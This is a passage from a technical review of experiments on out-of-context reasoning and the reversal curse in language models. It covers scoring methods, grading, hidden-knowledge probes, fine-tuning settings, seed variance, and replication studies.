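Xu, Ma and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, made a similar comparison for methods that change individual facts in a trained model. For example, they edited a model to complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England", then asked it for the capital of England. The edit should change the answer from "London" to "Paris".

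In Llama 3 8B, most editing methods left the log-probability of the desired answer unchanged or lowered it. The original answer kept nearly the same probability and usually remained far more likely than the desired one. The exception was IKE, which raised the probability of the desired answer by putting the new fact in the prompt instead of changing the parameters.

Xu and colleagues compare the same answer before and after editing, whereas Berglund and colleagues compare correct and random names after training. A before-and-after comparison can mislead if editing lowers the probability of all answers, which could hide a gain for the right one. This is unlikely in Xu and colleagues' study because the original answer remained stable.

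### When loss improves but accuracy does not

Balesni and colleagues found a case where accuracy was at chance but the loss was not. When each training document contained both premises, Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions without written steps. The researchers then put other text between the premises. Personal details, such as a person's height and love of bouldering, made little difference.

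Facts about other people lowered accuracy more. These documents listed several people's marriages and then their spouses' birthplaces, so other people's facts separated Russ's marriage from Hay's birthplace. With three other triplets (each a person, a spouse and a city), accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, accuracy dropped to chance, but the loss was still lower on correct answers than on random ones. When the two premises were in separate documents, these losses were nearly identical throughout training.

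Judged by accuracy alone, ten triplets and separate documents appear to have the same effect. Balesni and colleagues take the lower loss as a sign that the model still learned some two-hop reasoning. But a direct association between "Russ" and "Showing", which appeared in the same document, could also explain it. The shuffled-answer baseline can't rule this out because it tests whether the model connects Russ to Showing, not how. A narrower baseline would compare Showing only with the other cities in Russ's documents. If the advantage disappeared, the model would have learned only which cities appeared near Russ's name.

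### Practical limits of probability scores

Users of many commercial models can't look up the probability of an arbitrary answer. Balesni and colleagues therefore report losses for the open-weight Llama and Qwen models but only accuracy for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An experimenter can estimate a probability by randomly sampling many replies to the same question. This works for an answer with a probability of 0.05, which should appear about five times in 100 replies. But an answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 replies, and the names in the reversal experiment would require tens of thousands of replies.

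Longer answers tend to score lower because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A common correction is the geometric mean per token, but this can make a name look better known than it is. Suppose a model gives "Uriah" a probability of 0.001, and "Hawthorne" a probability of 0.9 after "Uriah". The whole name has a probability of 0.0009, but the geometric mean is 0.03. Reporting the first token separately avoids this problem. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) also found that scores still correlated with answer length after dividing by the number of bytes. The shuffled-answer baseline helps because it contains the same answers, so differences in length largely cancel out.

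Comparisons between models are less reliable than comparisons within one. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) recommends using the rank of the correct token among all possible tokens, because instruction training distorts probabilities and makes base and chat models hard to compare. But rank, like raw loss, also improves when a model learns only that the answer is a city.

Probabilities can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked multiple-choice science questions using 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma 2 9B by the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged its written answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A model may have learned the answer but start its reply with words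 the scoring method does not count. Averaging over ten prompts, as Berglund and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

Even a well-measured probability may be weak evidence of knowledge. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) found that the link between an answer's probability and its correctness varied across datasets and was stronger where models were more accurate. Experimenters rely on probabilities most when accuracy is near zero, so that is also when they most need the shuffled baseline.

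Restricting a model to the answers in the test set, as Balesni and colleagues did, can expose partial knowledge. In the table above, this would rule out Paris and turn a wrong answer into a right one. It would also raise the chance level from almost zero to 10%, so a score of 10%, which would be impressive in an open-ended test, would be no better than guessing.

### Grading replies

A strict grading program rejects correct answers in unexpected wording, while a lenient judge can accept replies that are only partly right. Balesni and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether each reply to their questions about real facts "contains" the content of the correct answer, so a reply that named two cities might pass if one of them was correct.

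In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured the opposite error. They sampled many replies to questions about real people, books, products and musicians, and estimated that exact matching recognized only 20% of the correct answers about spouses. Their language-model judge recognized essentially all of them, and about 96% of the answers it accepted were correct. *JudgeSense* (2026) cautions that a judge's sensitivity to wording also needs measuring. Exact matching is usually safe for invented one-word answers such as "Showing".

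Some replies are correct but too general, such as "Finland" when the question asks for a city. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, labelled these separately and left them out of the accuracy calculation. Together with refusals and answers the judge could not verify, they made up less than 5% of replies, and handling them differently barely changed the results. In a two-hop test, it would be better to report them separately, because naming the right country may indicate partial knowledge.

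### Knowledge that models hold but do not state

A model may contain information that affects neither its answers nor their probabilities. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a model could have inferred the reverse of a fact without stating it when asked. Allen-Zhu and Li's biography experiments gave an early example, in which small models memorized facts but could not answer questions about them.

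Gekhman and colleagues measure this hidden knowledge by testing how well different scores rank possible answers to a question:

K = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (number of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer)

One study compared scores based on a model's output probabilities with the score of a probe trained to recognize correct answers from the model's internal state. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW also has an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. The study paired each of two correct answers with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The answers' probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs, the model's judgments of whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in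 all eight.

Across three models and about 1,700 questions, K was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. This shows that a trained classifier could extract the information, but not that the model could use it in its own reasoning. Because output probabilities can miss such information, the reversal results rule out a large rise in the correct name's probability but not a trace of the reversed fact inside the model.

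Calderon and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge using only models' replies. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four ordinary questions about it, two in the original direction and two in reverse. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written or hidden reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them.

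The models did worse on reverse questions when they had to produce the answer. GPT-5, for instance, recalled 74% of the facts it had encoded in reverse and 83% in the original direction. In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models store the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

The multiple-choice result has another explanation. If a question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, a model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether the club matches, which needs only the original direction. The same shortcut may explain a gap in Xu and colleagues' editing experiments. After editing with a method called AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B answered 0.88% of open reverse questions as desired, but 30.24% of yes-or-no questions such as whether the capital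 of England is Paris. The desired answer was always "yes", so a general shift toward "yes" could also have raised the second score. The probability test in *The Reversal Curse* avoids both problems because the prompt never mentions the name.

Calderon and colleagues also found that when models trained to reason did so before answering, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. These were single facts, so the models did not have to combine anything. When a model succeeds with a chain of thought and fails without one, the written steps may therefore be helping it recall facts rather than combine them.

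Correct one-hop answers don't show whether a model can reason with the facts it recalls either. Mehri and Schütze distinguish active facts, which a model can use to infer something new, from inert facts, which it can recall but not use this way in a given task. In their emblem experiments, the classifier test described earlier predicted a model's answers about new places better than its recall of the trained facts did.

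## Learning rate, epochs, fine-tuning method and random seeds

Training settings also affect whether a model can use a trained fact or only recite it. A model trained on the same sentences about Russ and Hay can succeed with one setting and fail with another.

### How much training each fact gets

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters through many small updates. In the simplest version, each update is

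new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope of the loss

The slope is how fast the loss rises as the parameter increases, and the learning rate sets the size of the step. The batch size is the number of training examples used for each update, and an epoch is one pass through the training data.

A model never learns the premises if the updates are too few or too small, but too many updates may make it tie a fact to one wording. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, trained GPT-4o on questions about recent news, including the temperature at the first pitch at Dodger Stadium on September 8, 2024. The model learned the answer, 103 °F, but answered 93 when the researchers reworded the question. It still answered 103 when they kept the original wording but changed the year to one in the future.

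Heavy training can also damage what the model already knew. This is a particular risk in semi-synthetic tests, because they rely on one real fact. The experimenter should therefore check the real facts again after fine-tuning. In the semi-synthetic test by Balesni and colleagues, models correctly answered over 99% of questions about the invented facts but only about 65% of those about the real ones.

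It is unclear how many epochs are too many. The chatbot models of Berglund and colleagues did better after one epoch of identical copies than after five, but no score was clearly above the untrained model's, so this is weak evidence of overtraining. Wu and colleagues saw the opposite trend in OpenAI's models, which memorized the training questions within 10 to 20 epochs but kept improving on modified questions up to 30 epochs.

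These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies repeated each fact a different number of times per epoch. Each chatbot description appeared 300 times per epoch, so five epochs meant 1,500 exposures. Wu and colleagues trained on one question per fact, so 30 epochs meant only 30 exposures. The table therefore includes how many times each tested fact appeared in training.

| Test | Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Exposures per fact |
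|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues: paraphrased chatbot descriptions, GPT-3 | 0.4 × OpenAI's secret pretraining rate | 8 | 1 | 300 |
| The same, LLaMA | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 or 1,024 | 1 | 300 |
| Balesni and colleagues: two invented facts, Llama 3 8B | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| The same, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 16 | 1 | 30 |
| The same, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 6 × an undisclosed rate | 45 | 1 | 30 |
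| Balesni and colleagues: one invented and one real fact, Llama 3 8B | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues: invented people, five commercial models | Company default | 1 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 30 |

Researchers chose some training settings for reasons that had little to do with the test. Berglund and colleagues took their GPT-3 settings from an earlier, simpler version of the task and did not retune them. Their batch size for LLaMA depended on how many GPUs they used, so some runs had half as many updates per epoch as others.

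Models can still generalize after many exposures to the same facts. Mehri and Schütze trained models for 20 epochs on four wordings of each emblem fact, for a total of 80 exposures per fact. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, and many could still infer the emblems of new places when asked in a fifth wording.

### When only some learning rates work

The learning rate alone can determine whether out-of-context reasoning appears. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) trained the open model OLMo-7B on invented facts such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo." They tested whether it would complete a sentence about the language of John Doe's city with "Japanese". During training, the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of the possible answers, although the training text never stated it. But this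 often happened only at certain learning rates, so the researchers concentrated on the rates at which it was most reliable.

That is a sensible choice for studying how a model makes the inference, but it does not show how often the inference would succeed at a learning rate chosen for other reasons. It also means that a failure at one learning rate is weak evidence that a model can't reason from the facts.

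Training settings matter when comparing Balesni and colleagues' two main results, because they differed greatly between the experiments. Llama 3 8B was at chance on two-hop questions when both facts were invented, but reached about 20% when one was real. The first experiment had 68,580 examples in batches of 16, or about 4,300 updates. A typical dataset in the second had about 20 facts, which gives roughly 100 updates over 20 epochs, at a learning rate 13 times lower. Adding up the learning rates of all the updates gives a total about 570 times larger in the first experiment, though this is only a rough measure of how much the model changed, since updates can cancel out.

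Perhaps the heavier training made the facts unusable for reasoning. Balesni and colleagues report in a footnote that learning rate, number of epochs and paraphrases did not explain the difference in results in preliminary experiments. This makes the training settings a less likely explanation but does not rule them out. The footnote gives no scores and does not list the combinations they tried. If only a narrow range of learning rates works, as Feng and colleagues found in their tests, a coarse search could miss it. The experiments also differed in batch size and in the number of invented facts, about 20 per dataset compared with 1,386.

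In a convincing check, the experimenter would train the model on both kinds of facts at the same learning rates and numbers of epochs, with several seeds for each combination. They would publish the one-hop and two-hop scores for every combination. If the model failed to combine two invented facts at every setting where it had learned both, the settings would no longer plausibly explain the failure.

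### Which parameters can change

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter. LoRA trains only two thin matrices, B and A, for each original matrix W:

new matrix = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. This saves memory but restricts the changes training can make, and in some experiments LoRA did little more than add nearly the same vector to every token. If a model fails a test after LoRA training, the limits of LoRA may therefore be the cause.

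Full fine-tuning does not fix every failure. Allen-Zhu and Li tried both LoRA and full fine-tuning on models that had memorized one unvaried biography per person. Neither method taught the models to answer questions about new people at any setting, even when pretraining had included each biography 1,350 times. The models failed because of how they had stored the facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), a later paper in the same series, describes a similar limit for skills. LoRA failed to teach a model to correct its own mistakes in mathematics, and full fine-tuning also failed unless it lasted about as long as pretraining.

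The choice of layers to train also matters. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and Feng and colleagues fine-tuned either the early or the late ones. Training the early layers let the model use a new fact as the first step of an inference, as with John Doe's city and its language. It did not help when the new fact was the second step, as when a model that has learned who is mayor of Tokyo has to name the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple. Training the late layers had the opposite effect. An experimenter who trained only half the layers could therefore conclude that a model can or can't combine facts, depending on which half.

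### Training only new symbols

The most restrictive method trains only the representations of new tokens. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new symbols to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, an early version of their study of abstract symbols. They trained only the symbols' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model, on yes-or-no questions about relations such as a < b. For ten symbols in Llama, they trained about 41,000 numbers out of 8 billion. Because the rest of the model did not change, any general ability to compare symbols must have been there already.

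The first version of the training data shows how a high score can mislead. For the "less than" relation, it contained only true statements about neighboring symbols, such as a < b and b < c. After training on this data, Llama judged statements such as a < c correctly 97% to 99% of the time. But it rejected false statements such as b < a only 1% of the time, so it had mostly learned to call everything true.

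When the researchers added false statements to the training data, Llama's accuracy on statements such as a < c ranged from 55% to 90%. When the information was in the prompt instead, accuracy was 37% to 39%. After training, accuracy tended to be higher for symbols that were further apart in the order, but distant pairs should be harder if the model worked through the chain one link at a time. A better explanation is that training had placed the symbols on a rough scale, much as models represent numbers. In the published version, Shaki and colleagues conclude that the core reasoning happens during training, not when the model answers. The method therefore provides good evidence that training can organize separate facts, but weak evidence that a model links them when it receives a question.

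### Fine-tuning by a company's hidden procedure

Researchers can't download models such as GPT-4o, so they send their data to a company that does the fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues tested these services, OpenAI let users set the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but did not disclose whether it used a method like LoRA. Google also let users choose an "adapter size", which suggests it trained added parameters.

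Wu and colleagues invented 25 people with names such as Falekefud Rabajevu and trained models on six facts about each.

| Model | Training questions | Reworded questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 89% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 19% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5% | 1% |

GPT-4o was generally stronger than GPT-4o mini but did far worse on the reworded questions. Balesni and colleagues suggest that this weakness may explain why GPT-4o also did worse on their two-hop questions with written steps. The Gemini models mostly replied that they knew of no such person, even after 30 epochs. Outsiders can't tell whether such differences come from the models or from the way the companies train them. Comparing model sizes through these services therefore gives weak evidence about how reasoning ability changes with size.

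### Test questions and training runs

Scores vary for two reasons. A particular set of test questions may be unusually easy or hard for a model, and a particular training run may produce an unusually good or bad model. Asking more questions reduces only the first kind of variation. (Prompt formats add more variation, but testing one model in several formats doesn't replace repeated training either.)

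Suppose an experimenter trains a model with three seeds, and the resulting models score 5%, 20% and 35%.

mean = (5 + 20 + 35) / 3 = 20%

standard deviation = √((15² + 0² + 15²) / 2) = 15 points

standard error = 15 / √3 ≈ 8.7 points

95% interval = 20 ± 4.30 × 8.7, or about −17% to 57%

The factor 4.30 is for two degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of runs. With many runs it would be close to 1.96. Accuracy can't be negative, and three runs are too few to check the assumption that scores follow a bell curve. But the interval is so wide that the experiment has established little. The average accuracy could be at chance or above 50%.

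The result would have looked much more conclusive if only the 35% model had been tested. On 243 questions, as in Balesni and colleagues' test of invented couples, the usual 95% interval for that model is 29% to 41%. This interval estimates how well the same model would do on similar questions. It doesn't predict how a model from another run would do, and it excludes the mean of the three runs.

The following formula separates the two sources of variation:

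standard error = √(s²/R + p(1 − p)/(R × N))

Here R is the number of runs, N is the number of questions per run, p is the average accuracy and s is the standard deviation of the models' true accuracies. The results below are for p = 0.20, s = 0.15 and independent questions.

| Runs | Questions per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 243 | 8.8 points |
| 3 | 24,300 | 8.7 points |
| 12 | 243 | 4.4 points |

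A hundred times as many questions barely helps, while four times as many runs halves the error.

Runs also have to be independent. In Berglund and colleagues' experiment with the hidden reward for German, the 50 runs per version came from only five fine-tuned models. If all the variation came from the fine-tuning, the standard error of the 9.16 reward would be about 0.5 instead of 0.17. That is still small compared with the gap of more than 8 points from the control, but an error that large could matter for a smaller effect.

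Changing only the seed also leaves the invented facts the same, and one random set of marriages may be easier to learn than another. Mehri and Schütze therefore repeated their experiment with new random pairings as well as new seeds, and their main result held. Balesni and colleagues used 17 datasets in the semi-synthetic test, with three seeds for each. These 51 runs support a general conclusion much better than 51 runs on the same 20 facts would.

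### How choosing the best run inflates a score

If scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 15 points, the best of three runs will average about 33% and the best of ten about 43%. The best score rises only because more runs give more chances of a high score, even though the training is no better.

Picking the best of several runs can show an effect where there is none. Suppose a model that knows none of the facts answers 20 questions, each with a 5% chance of a correct guess. A single run has about an 8% chance of scoring 15% or more. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does so is 54%.

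The same problem arises when an experimenter tries several learning rates or numbers of epochs and reports the highest score. Wu and colleagues reported each model's best result across different numbers of epochs. This favors the fine-tuned models, which makes their failures more convincing. In one test, the model had to combine facts from separate training examples to say which of two invented people was heavier. Even with the best number of epochs, accuracy fell from 37% to 30% for GPT-4o mini and from 35% to 29% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It rose from 34% to 39% for GPT-4o, but with about 150 questions, that change could be noise.

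Searching for good settings is legitimate, especially if the question is whether a model can ever make the inference. But, as with prompts, the experimenter should choose the settings on separate questions, or on one-hop accuracy alone, then train again with new seeds and count only the new runs toward the final score. In a comparison, both sides need the same amount of searching, or the side with more attempts has an advantage.

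### When repeated runs are too expensive

Variation between random seeds can also hide a real difference. Allen-Zhu's "Part 4.2" studies Canon layers, small additions that pass information between neighboring tokens. In earlier experiments with models of 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the benefit was generally smaller than the variation between seeds. With at least ten times as many tokens and better data, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average score across 13 benchmarks than the best run without them in all four settings tested with standard Transformers.

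The largest runs cost about $100,000 each, so Allen-Zhu trained each design at two or three learning rates instead of repeating runs with different seeds. Each extra run tests whether the result repeats and whether it depends on the learning rate, but when two runs disagree, the difference could come from the learning rate or from chance. The paper's summary tables show the best score on each task, so one row can combine several runs, but an appendix lists every run separately.

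Matched pairs make a small number of runs more informative, which helps when each run takes a lot of compute. Allen-Zhu compared Transformers with and without Canon layers in pairs that shared a learning rate, seed and data order. The version with Canon layers performed better in all eight comparisons. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Experimenters testing out-of-context reasoning can likewise train the main model and its control with matching seeds and analyze the difference within each pair.

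A single training run gives different scores depending on when it stops. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by 2 to 3 points between saved versions of the same model. In long runs on small models, accuracy can rise and then fall. Experimenters should therefore fix the stopping point in advance or report accuracy over the whole run.

"Part 4.2" also includes a two-hop test. The prompt gives three people's birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and the model has to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Most models scored close to chance, but these scores are not evidence about out-of-context reasoning because the facts are in the prompt.

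In most fine-tuning experiments, cost doesn't justify using few seeds. A run of about 100 updates on 20 invented facts costs very little next to a $100,000 pretraining run, so researchers should usually be able to afford a dozen repeats.

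## Reversal tests and the dispute over the reversal curse

A reversal test needs only one premise. The model learns a fact about an invented person in one order, then has to answer a question that requires recalling it in the reverse order. Models that predict text from left to right usually fail, whatever the training settings, and researchers disagree about what the failure means.

### The original experiments

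For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, each with a unique description. They randomly divided the name-description pairs into three groups of 30. In the first group, the training text always gives the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." In the second, it gives the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Pairs in the third group appear in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible. Each pair has 30 paraphrases per order, which makes 900 documents for each of the first two groups and 1,800 for the third, or 3,600 in total.

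The researchers then asked about the first two groups in both orders, with ten new prompts per fact. The largest GPT-3 model had these scores:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% score is partly due to exact matching, since a long description is harder to match exactly than a name. The 0.0% score is below chance, because picking at random among the 30 names in the right group would score 3.3%. The model probably favored names that had appeared at the end of training sentences, as Lampinen and colleagues later observed, and none of those names was a correct answer.

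To try to eliminate the failure, Berglund and colleagues tested 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size for the smallest GPT-3 model and 12 for LLaMA-7B. They also tried larger GPT-3 models, a dataset of 40,000 documents, and prompt tuning, which trains an added prefix and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero, and the correct name was no more probable than a random one. But when the prompt stated the fact in one order, GPT-3 models of every size gave it in the other order at least 96% of the time, so they evidently understood the question.

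In another experiment, LLaMA models were trained on instructions worded either "Answer <question> with <answer>" or "Answer with <answer> when you see <question>." The training text covered 1,100 questions, and for 1,000 of them it also showed the model answering as instructed. On the other 100, models scored above 80% when the instructions put the question first and below 7% when they put the answer first. Even these few correct answers probably required no reversal, because a model could sometimes be right by guessing an answer that suited the question.

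### Why the celebrity test is weaker evidence

The best-known example of the curse comes from a test that used facts about real people and no fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked for a child of each parent. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. For example, GPT-4 identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

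Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text. Many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few sentences start with her name and lead to his. The gap is expected if a model learns each order separately, but it could also arise because the model knows less about obscure people. The 33% success rate is just as ambiguous, since GPT-4 may have been trained on those facts in both orders.

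The selection of pairs also favored naming the parent. Berglund and colleagues kept only parents whom GPT-4 had already named, so unreliable knowledge could lower only the score for naming children. GPT-4's training may also have taught it to withhold information about private individuals, so they tested LLaMA base models, which have had no such training. These models were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

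### Replications

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the same asymmetry in models pretrained on ordinary text. An influence function estimates how much adding a piece of training text would change the probability of a given completion, without retraining the model. The researchers applied it to the invented statement "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." Reworded versions strongly influenced the completion "Zorald Pfaff" when the name came last. When the name came first, the influence was much weaker, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference, so the remaining influence came from the name alone.

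Translation showed a similar effect. When a model with 52 billion parameters translated English into Mandarin, the most influential training texts mostly had the English first. Reversing the order in one of them cut its influence score from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 that the Mandarin text scored alone. But influence functions approximate the effect of small changes near the end of training, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still learn to reverse facts through processes the method misses.

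In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.2* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on their biographies of 100,000 invented people. Every biography began with the person's name. They also trained the models to answer reverse questions about half of the people, such as who was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton and studied Communications at MIT. They then tested the models on the other half. Accuracy was close to zero even when the question gave all six facts and asked only for a first name. Varied wording, shuffled sentences, larger models and 50 times as much data didn't help. Accuracy rose only when the biographies were changed to give some of the facts before the name, so the question no longer required a reversal.

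This is stronger evidence than the fine-tuning result. The models learned the facts in pretraining, so brief fine-tuning can't explain the failure, and they had also been trained on reverse questions about 50,000 people.

The same study found order effects within a single fact. Some models could give a full birth date, such as "October 2, 1996," but not the year alone, which comes last in the date. Models also had difficulty using facts they could recall well. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, a model was only 76% accurate at determining whether someone was born in an even month, but 94% accurate if it wrote out the month first. Writing out the month helps because the model can retrieve it from the person's name, but in a reversal test the model isn't given the name.

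Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, where it could produce the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the preceding one 0.8%. This is a better test than the celebrity one because a novel's sentences nearly always appear in the same order. With Bible verses, GPT-4 could work backward by writing out steps. It gave the verse's number, subtracted one and recalled the verse with that number, so each lookup ran in a familiar direction.

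### Logic or retrieval

Berglund and colleagues present the reversal curse as a failure of logical deduction, but they call this a simplification. Their more careful claim is that models fail to learn a pattern in their training data. Real documents often state a fact in both orders, so a model that had learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to the second order after training on the first.

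Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, tried to test separately whether models can infer an inverse relation and whether they can handle names in reverse order. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For some families, the text said that A is the father of B but never that B is the son of A. The question "Who is the son of A?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the names in their original order. With suitable amounts of training data, models answered over 95% of such questions correctly, but they did much worse when the question reversed the order of the names. The researchers conclude that the models had learned the relation and that left-to-right prediction caused the failure.

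The 95% result doesn't quite establish that. A model might answer "B" only because B followed A in training, whatever the relation. Asking about a relation that A and B do not have would expose this shortcut. Still, Berglund and colleagues' own control supports the same conclusion. Their models reversed facts almost perfectly when the facts were in the prompt, so they can apply the rule but can't retrieve a fact learned in training when asked about it in the reverse direction.

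### Whether "B is A" follows from "A is B"

Some apparent failures may be due to the test question. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, caution that "A is B" and "B is A" are only schematic notation. A fair test needs a reverse question whose answer follows from the trained fact. For example, "Hay is a doctor" is not enough to identify Hay from a question about a doctor, but "Hay is the doctor who treated Russ" might be.

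Family relations are easy to reverse incorrectly. If A is the father of B, B may be A's daughter, and if A is the brother of B, B may be A's sister. Zhu and colleagues treat "father" and "son" as inverses and "brother" as symmetric. These rules always hold in their invented families, but their models may have learned a regularity of the dataset instead of the logic of the English words. In the celebrity test, Berglund and colleagues allowed GPT-4 ten attempts because a parent may have several children. Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's questions also have more than one right answer, since many people can share a birth date.

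This objection does not affect the main result. The invented descriptions in *The Reversal Curse* each fit only one person, so "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" has exactly one answer. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also failed when the question gave enough detail to identify a single person.

### The training objective as the cause

A model that always reads "Daphne Barrington" before the title of the film learns to raise

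P(film | name comes before it)

but a reverse question depends on

P(name | film comes before it)

The training text does not directly adjust the second probability. Bayes' rule does not require it to increase either, because the two orders are different strings of text.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, tested whether the training objective causes the reversal curse. They trained Llama and GLM models on the invented celebrities and tested the facts that had the name first. GLM models can learn either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks with text visible on both sides.

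| Model | Training objective | Same order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-2B | Next token | 69% | 0% |
| GLM-2B | Filling blanks | 72% | 88% |
| GLM-10B | Next token | 72% | 0% |
| GLM-10B | Filling blanks | 63% | 74% |
| Llama-7B | Next token | 67% | 0% |
| Llama-13B | Next token | 59% | 0% |

The comparison within GLM is convincing because the model and the facts stay the same. Lv and colleagues also adapted Llama to a similar objective, which raised its reverse accuracy by about 70 points.

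But these models may not have inferred anything from a fact learned in one direction. If training blanks out the name in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'," the model has to predict the name from the film, which is what the reverse question asks for. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this with BERT, which fills in blanks using text on both sides, and with a left-to-right model that first read each sentence with parts blanked out and then had to predict the complete sentence. In a second version of the training, they blanked out other words but never the name or term that a reverse question would ask for.

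| Dataset | BERT-style training | Left-to-right model with blanks | Either, if training never blanks out the reverse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The model therefore has to be trained to predict the name from the description; seeing text on both sides is not enough. For a test of out-of-context reasoning, such training comes close to putting the conclusion in the training data.

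Some generalization remains to be explained, however. The model learns to fill the blank in "___ is B" and then has to fill it in "B is ___", where the known item is on the other side. Jeon and colleagues studied this step in masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens in any order. For a model with one layer, they write B's contribution to the score of answer A as

α × Y

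where Y measures how strongly B suggests A, regardless of position, and α measures how much attention the blank pays to B. Training in one order increases Y, and the other order uses the same Y. It benefits as long as the blank still pays attention to B. The proof covers only this simple model and makes strong assumptions, but the researchers found patterns consistent with it in two large diffusion models.

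Next-token prediction doesn't make reversal impossible either. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept this objective but added training sentences that seem to carry no information, such as "The name of Alice is Alice" or "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice." A pretrained model with 1 billion parameters then answered up to 50% of reverse questions, compared with almost none after training on the original facts alone.

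If the model has learned that Alice's husband is Bob, then a sentence of the second kind, such as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice," may teach it much the same thing as "The wife of Bob is Alice." Ma and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model. In effect, the model learns that "Alice's husband" is named Bob and has Alice as his wife, and then infers that someone else named Bob has the same wife. This counts as an inference, but the added sentences supply a premise that ordinary training text would rarely state.

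### What success with both names in the prompt means

Multiple-choice tests give different results. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, trained six chat models on the invented celebrities and compared their scores on open questions with their scores on four-option questions. The table gives the range across the models. The open-question scores measure the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the reply.

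| Order in training | Question asks for | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 92–97% | 65–75% |
| Name first | Name (reverse) | 0–4% | 65–78% |
| Description first | Name | 85–94% | 22–31% |
| Description first | Description (reverse) | 5–11% | 24–28% |

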